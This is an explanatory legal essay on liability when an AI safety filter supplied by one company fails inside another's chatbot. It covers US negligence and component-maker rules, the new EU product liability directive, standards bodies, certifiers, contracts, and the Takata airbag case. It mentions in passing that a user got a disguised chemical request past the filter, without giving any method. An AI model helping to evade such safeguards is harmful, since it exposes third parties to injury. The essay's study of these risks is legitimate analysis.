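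Suppose a second check would cost Alder $300,000 a year, and without it, there is a 10% chance each year of a $4 million injury. The expected harm is $400,000 a year. If the second check prevented 90% of those injuries, it would save $360,000 a year, and leaving it out would be negligent. If it made many of the same mistakes as Birch's model and prevented only half, it would save $200,000, and leaving it out would be reasonable. Judges and juries rarely have such exact figures, but evidence that two filters make the same mistakes could help decide a case.

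### Whether the White House accord raises the standard

The neighbour can't sue Alder just for breaking the White House accord, which is voluntary. But if Alder had signed it, the neighbour's lawyers could use it as evidence, because Alder would find it hard to argue that monitoring for chemical threats was impractical after promising to do it. A developer that hadn't signed might face a similar argument. In the tug case, a single company's use of radios helped to show that the others were too slow to adopt them, and the accord has six signatories.

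A court would have good reasons to give the accord little weight. It doesn't specify how many dangerous requests a filter should catch. American courts also tend not to treat a company's own promises as the legal minimum, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves ambitious rules.

The minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 could matter more. If they required a second check on chemistry questions and Alder had none, the neighbour could point to a specific precaution that Alder had not taken. If Alder had met the standards, it could cite them in its defence, though under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could still find the whole industry's precautions inadequate.

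McDermott, a law firm, warns that another voluntary scheme, the framework in a June 2026 executive order that gives the government early access to models, could become a standard of care. The federal AI task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts. As of early December, no public ruling addresses whether the accord changes what courts expect.

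### What the component's maker owes

Under American law, Birch is liable to the neighbour if its model was defective and the defect caused the injury. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the model into Alder's chatbot and the combination was defective.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this rule to AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, and Google, where the company's founders had worked on an earlier language model. Google replied that it hadn't made or distributed the app.

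The judge let the claim against Google continue in May 2025. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would be enough to win. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was first built at Google, that Google had contributed technology to it, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services. The judge ruled that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a component.

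Under the ruling, however, using technology similar to what Google had published wouldn't have made Google a component supplier. The judge contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case in which a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn didn't count as substantial participation.

| What Birch did | Its likely position under the component rule |
|---|---|
| Published a method, which Alder used to build its own filter | Probably not liable, because it supplied no component |
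| Supplied a finished model, which Alder installed alone | Liable if the model itself was defective |
| Adapted the model to Alder's chatbot and chose the threshold | Also liable if the combination was defective |

One missed request doesn't prove that Birch's model was defective, since every filter misses some. The neighbour would need stronger evidence, such as proof that a practical design change would have caught the request. If Alder had set the threshold so high that the model flagged almost nothing, Alder would probably be at fault.

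The court also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI do wrong. Garcia's evidence included research by Google employees on the dangers of the company's models. A maker of safeguards might therefore see a risk in writing down what its tests find, but a court could also find it negligent for not testing.

Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Garcia's lawyer, who called the ruling on Google historic, and a Google spokesperson, who denied that the company had made any component of the app. No court decided who was right. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Dawn reports that the settlements covered lawsuits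 in four states and that the terms were secret. *Garcia* therefore shows that a component claim can survive an early challenge, but it doesn't show that such a claim can win at trial.

If both Alder and Birch are liable, each company's share of the costs may not match its share of the blame. Suppose a California jury finds both companies liable for negligence and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the user, 30% to Alder and 20% to Birch. Any of the three may have to pay all of the $3 million in financial losses, but each pays only its own share of the $1 million for pain and suffering. If the user has no money and Birch is bankrupt, Alder pays $3.3 million, more than 80% of the total.

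### The new European directive

The neighbour will soon have an easier claim under European law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the EU corrected the original text, which had set the start a day later.

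Software counts as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Software can also be a component, so Birch's safeguard model would qualify as one.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. For products whose sole purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. This rule seems to fit safeguard models very well. Not every missed request is a defect, because courts must consider all the circumstances. The existence of a better filter also doesn't by itself make Birch's defective.

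If Birch's model was defective and made Alder's chatbot defective, the neighbour can claim the full amount from either company. The company that pays can then seek to recover some or all of the money from the other under national law. The user's crime doesn't reduce what either company owes the neighbour, as long as a defect also contributed to the injury.

These rules are stricter than what some of the industry has endorsed. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace in December 2026. According to The National, the principles call for developers and deployers to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". If that meant each company paid only in proportion to its blame, the neighbour would lose whatever a bankrupt company owed, whereas under the directive the solvent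 company would have to pay that amount too.

Alder and Birch might argue that the chatbot's answer, not the software, caused the injury. The directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction, but the court ruled that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. The neighbour would reply that the filter, unlike the newspaper, was software meant to stop dangerous answers. Courts will have to decide whether the newspaper ruling applies to such software.

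The directive also covers only harm to individuals, and only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. If Birch's filter had missed a request for malware, a family could claim for photographs the malware destroyed, but a company couldn't claim for lost sales.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over AI under national rules on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) interviewed an Italian member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties disagree about bringing the rules back.

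### Defences and the limits of compliance

Birch isn't liable under the directive if the defect came from the design of Alder's chatbot or from Alder's instructions. If Birch's safeguard model follows a policy written by Alder, Birch could use this exception when the policy didn't mention chemical weapons, but not when the policy clearly banned them and the model applied it incorrectly. Both companies therefore have reason to record the exact policy, threshold and model version used for every request.

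A company that merely followed a standard has much less protection. It can use compliance as a defence only if a legal requirement caused the defect, for example by forcing Alder to use a faulty filter. Otherwise, compliance is just one piece of evidence for the court to consider. Following a harmonised standard under the AI Act may therefore protect Alder from a regulator but not from the neighbour's claim. If a company breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective.

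Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whether or not Birch had it. If researchers had published the same trick for disguising a request, Birch would lose this defence even if it had missed their paper. If only members of the Frontier Model Forum had known of the trick, the result is less clear, because a court might not count privately shared knowledge as accessible.

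A maker's responsibility extends to updates. If Birch hosts the model and a bad update causes the failure, Birch can't defend itself by arguing that the original version was safe. Birch can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. But if Birch supplied a fix and Alder didn't install it, the delay was beyond Birch's control.

The companies hold evidence that the neighbour will need. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. German courts can go further and order suppliers and software providers that aren't being sued to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A supplier can still refuse to reveal trade secrets, and an independent expert can examine sensitive material such as training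 data without showing it to the other companies in the case. Rivals that share components will probably need this protection, since Alder might otherwise learn from a lawsuit how Birch trains its models.

### When free software is exempt

The directive exempts free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer wrote the filter and Alder built it into a paid chatbot, the neighbour could claim from Alder but not from the volunteer.

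It is less clear whether the exemption covers a safeguard model that a large company gives away. Under the directive, a free product can still count as supplied commercially. Putting open-source software on a public site isn't enough to make the supply commercial, and supply by a non-profit usually doesn't count as commercial. ROOST is a non-profit, so it is likely to be exempt. To qualify, OpenAI or Mistral would have to argue that a free filter was separate from the business it advertises.

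Liability could also depend on the licence. The directive describes open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 comes with a list of prohibited uses, so it may not qualify as open source even though anyone can download it.

A developer that changes a model can take over the manufacturer's responsibility. If Alder retrained Birch's filter outside Birch's control and substantially changed its risks, Alder would count as the manufacturer of the new version.

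### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries must write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many will probably miss the deadline. The table combines Reed Smith's survey from late summer with Germany's law, which appeared in October.

| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
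| First steps by late summer | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Other countries may have passed laws since. Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but its government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Ireland promised to meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland hadn't published a draft.

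If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, the neighbour has a problem, because a person generally can't use an EU directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to extend an older law that clearly excludes software.

The national laws will also differ. Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, which Germany keeps. The directive lets a small software maker agree with its customer that the customer won't seek recourse against it. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) point out in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. Germany considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

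Britain is moving in the same direction. In October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products, but it won't publish its final report until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

### What the AI Act requires of suppliers

The EU's AI Act also deals with component makers, but it regulates how they cooperate with system providers, not who must pay compensation. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or other component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to follow the Act.

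The duty doesn't cover Alder's ordinary chatbot. But if Alder sold a version that ranked job applicants, it would need such an agreement with Birch. Birch might have to explain how it tested the filter and warn of known weaknesses. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often more complicated than the fixed roles in the Act.

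Makers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A small classifier that only detects hate speech would probably be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a safeguard built from a general-purpose model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

The duty doesn't apply yet because it is part of the high-risk rules that the EU postponed. It applies to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Developers that want this information sooner have to ask for it in their contracts.

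### Standards bodies

The standards body in the example could be liable even though it neither made nor sold anything. In 1984, William Snyder caught HIV from a blood transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey. There was no direct test for the virus yet, but blood banks could have used a hepatitis test to exclude many infected donors. The American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for its members and inspected them, hadn't recommended that test.

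In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a jury verdict that held the association responsible for 30% of losses of $1.35 million, or $405,000. The association had encouraged hospitals, patients and governments to rely on its standards, so it had to write them with reasonable care.

A California appeal court reached the opposite result in 1999, in a similar case against the same association. The court feared that liability would discourage such associations from setting standards. Many AI developers are based in California, so the decision could matter for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

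The Authority would resemble the blood association more than a group that only publishes technical documents, since it might require members to follow its rules and might accredit their auditors. The neighbour would have a serious claim against the Authority, at least in New Jersey, if it knew that its recommended test missed disguised questions about chemistry and kept the test because members disliked the cost of changing it. The claim would be much weaker if nobody knew of a better test.

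### Certifiers

A certifier's liability depends on what it agreed to check and what it noticed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance and never tested the implants. About 400,000 women worldwide had received the company's implants, and many of them sued TÜV Rheinland after the company collapsed in 2010.

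In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to act if they saw evidence that a product might break the rules. It left national courts to decide whether certifiers owed patients compensation. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim that year, but ruled in 2020 that certifiers can be liable to patients. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

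The EU also changed its medical device rules to require certifiers to make surprise visits. A certifier of chatbots could do something similar by sending test requests through ordinary accounts. If it reviewed only the documents Alder chose to provide, it might have a narrower duty, but customers would also learn less from its certificate.

Liability could be a bigger problem for certifiers than for developers. Suppose a certifier charges $100,000 for each approval and a court makes it pay 10% of the neighbour's $4 million. That $400,000 would equal its fees from four approvals. Certifiers would have to charge more, buy insurance or refuse the riskiest products. Proposals to limit the liability of developers who have a verifier's approval would make the problem worse if they left certifiers as the easiest party to sue.

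### What contracts can and can't change

Alder's contract with Birch affects which company finally pays, but not whether the neighbour is compensated. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, supplies software "as is", so the makers give no warranty and, as far as the law allows, accept no liability for damage. If Alder downloaded Birch's model under this licence, it would have very little chance of recovering its losses from Birch.

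Paid services usually offer only a little more protection. The standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic have capped most claims at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Both companies have also offered an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims against the customer, mainly those over copyright and other intellectual property. It wouldn't help a customer whose chatbot had contributed to an injury. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

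Suppose Alder pays Birch $200,000 a year under such a cap. The neighbour recovers $4 million from Alder, and the two companies agree that Birch was half to blame. Alder could recover $2 million from Birch without the cap, but with it Alder recovers only $200,000 and bears the other $3.8 million. Delta faces a similar gap in its dispute with CrowdStrike.

These terms can't prevent the neighbour from making a claim against Birch, because the neighbour never agreed to them. The European directive also forbids contracts that limit what an injured person can recover. But a contract can shift the cost afterwards. If Alder had promised to cover any claims arising from its use of the filter, Birch could pay the neighbour and then recover the money from Alder.

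The user, however, has accepted Alder's terms of service. In the United States, those terms might require the user's own claim to go to private arbitration.

### Takata's airbags

Many competing carmakers relied on the same faulty safety component, an airbag made by the Japanese supplier Takata, which couldn't pay for the resulting harm. The airbags used a chemical that could break down in heat and humidity. In a crash, the metal part that inflated the airbag could then explode and throw fragments at the people in the car.

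The Takata recalls involved 19 carmakers and about 67 million airbags in the United States, and roughly 100 million worldwide. Exploding airbags killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured at least 400. Takata had given carmakers false test results for years. It pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 and filed for bankruptcy a few months later.

| Who paid | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
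| Takata | $25 million | A criminal fine |
| Takata | $125 million | Compensation for injured people |
| Takata | $850 million | Compensation for carmakers |
| Seven carmakers | About $1.5 billion | Settlements with car owners over costs and lost value |
| Carmakers | Most of the cost of the recalls | New airbags, free to owners |

The $850 million for carmakers came to less than $13 for each airbag recalled in the United States. General Motors alone expected to spend $1.2 billion repairing seven million vehicles, or about $170 each. The carmakers had a strong claim against Takata, but it was worth little because Takata had little money left.

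A competitor, Key Safety Systems, bought most of Takata's business for about $1.6 billion, but it didn't take over the liability for the old airbags. Injured people could claim from a trust set up in the bankruptcy, and many also sued carmakers. Honda, Takata's largest customer, agreed to fund payments through the trust to people hurt in its cars.

Replacing a faulty AI safeguard would be much quicker than replacing a faulty car part, because users wouldn't have to take anything to a garage. The financial problem could be the same. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia could pay for many injuries, but ROOST started with $28 million, which would cover seven cases like the neighbour's. Alder should therefore find out whether Birch has enough money or insurance to pay, and run its own tests on the model instead of relying on Birch's results.

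### How liability affects sharing

A company that gives its filter away may take on a large risk and earn nothing for it. Suppose 1,000 companies use Birch's free filter, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $4 million injury that the filter should have prevented. If Birch must pay a fifth of the damages, its expected cost is $800,000 a year. Birch might decide to keep the filter private, even though sharing it would have made all 1,000 products safer.

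| Rule | Effect on publishing a component | Effect on adopting one |
|---|---|---|
| US component rule | Makers can publish sound models but may avoid helping customers install them | Adopters have to do more of the work themselves |
| *The T.J. Hooper* | A good free filter puts pressure on other developers to use one | Having no filter becomes harder to defend |
| EU joint liability | Commercial makers have reason to test more carefully | Adopters prefer makers that can pay |
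| EU open-source exemption | Non-profits can publish with less fear | Adopters may have nobody to share the cost with |
| "As is" licences and caps | Makers risk less | Adopters bear more of the loss |
| Liability for standards bodies and certifiers | Some may test more carefully, and others may withdraw | Certificates become more reliable but cost more |

The component rule may discourage Birch from helping customers install its filter, even though its engineers know the filter best and their help would make customers safer. The more they help, the easier it is to argue that Birch took a substantial part in building the finished product and is therefore liable. Birch could reduce the risk by publishing detailed instructions and recommended tests, and by charging enough for hands-on help to pay for insurance.

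The open-source exemption protects the people with the least money, but it removes one of their reasons to maintain what they publish. That may be acceptable if the companies that profit from the filter remain liable, because they can pay for its upkeep. OpenSSL's history suggests they may not pay until after a disaster.

Makers might also hesitate to release a fix if it looked like an admission that the old version was dangerous. Both legal systems try to prevent this. In American federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. Under the European directive, an update isn't enough to prove that the earlier version was defective.

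Adopters could deal with the risk of a bankrupt maker by buying insurance together. If 200 companies each paid $10,000 a year to the foundation that owned the filter, the foundation would have $2 million a year for insurance and upkeep. An injured person could then claim from a fund that still existed after the filter failed, and small developers could publish improvements without risking their businesses. The insurer would also want to know how often the filter failed, which would give the adopters a reason to report the attacks that got through.
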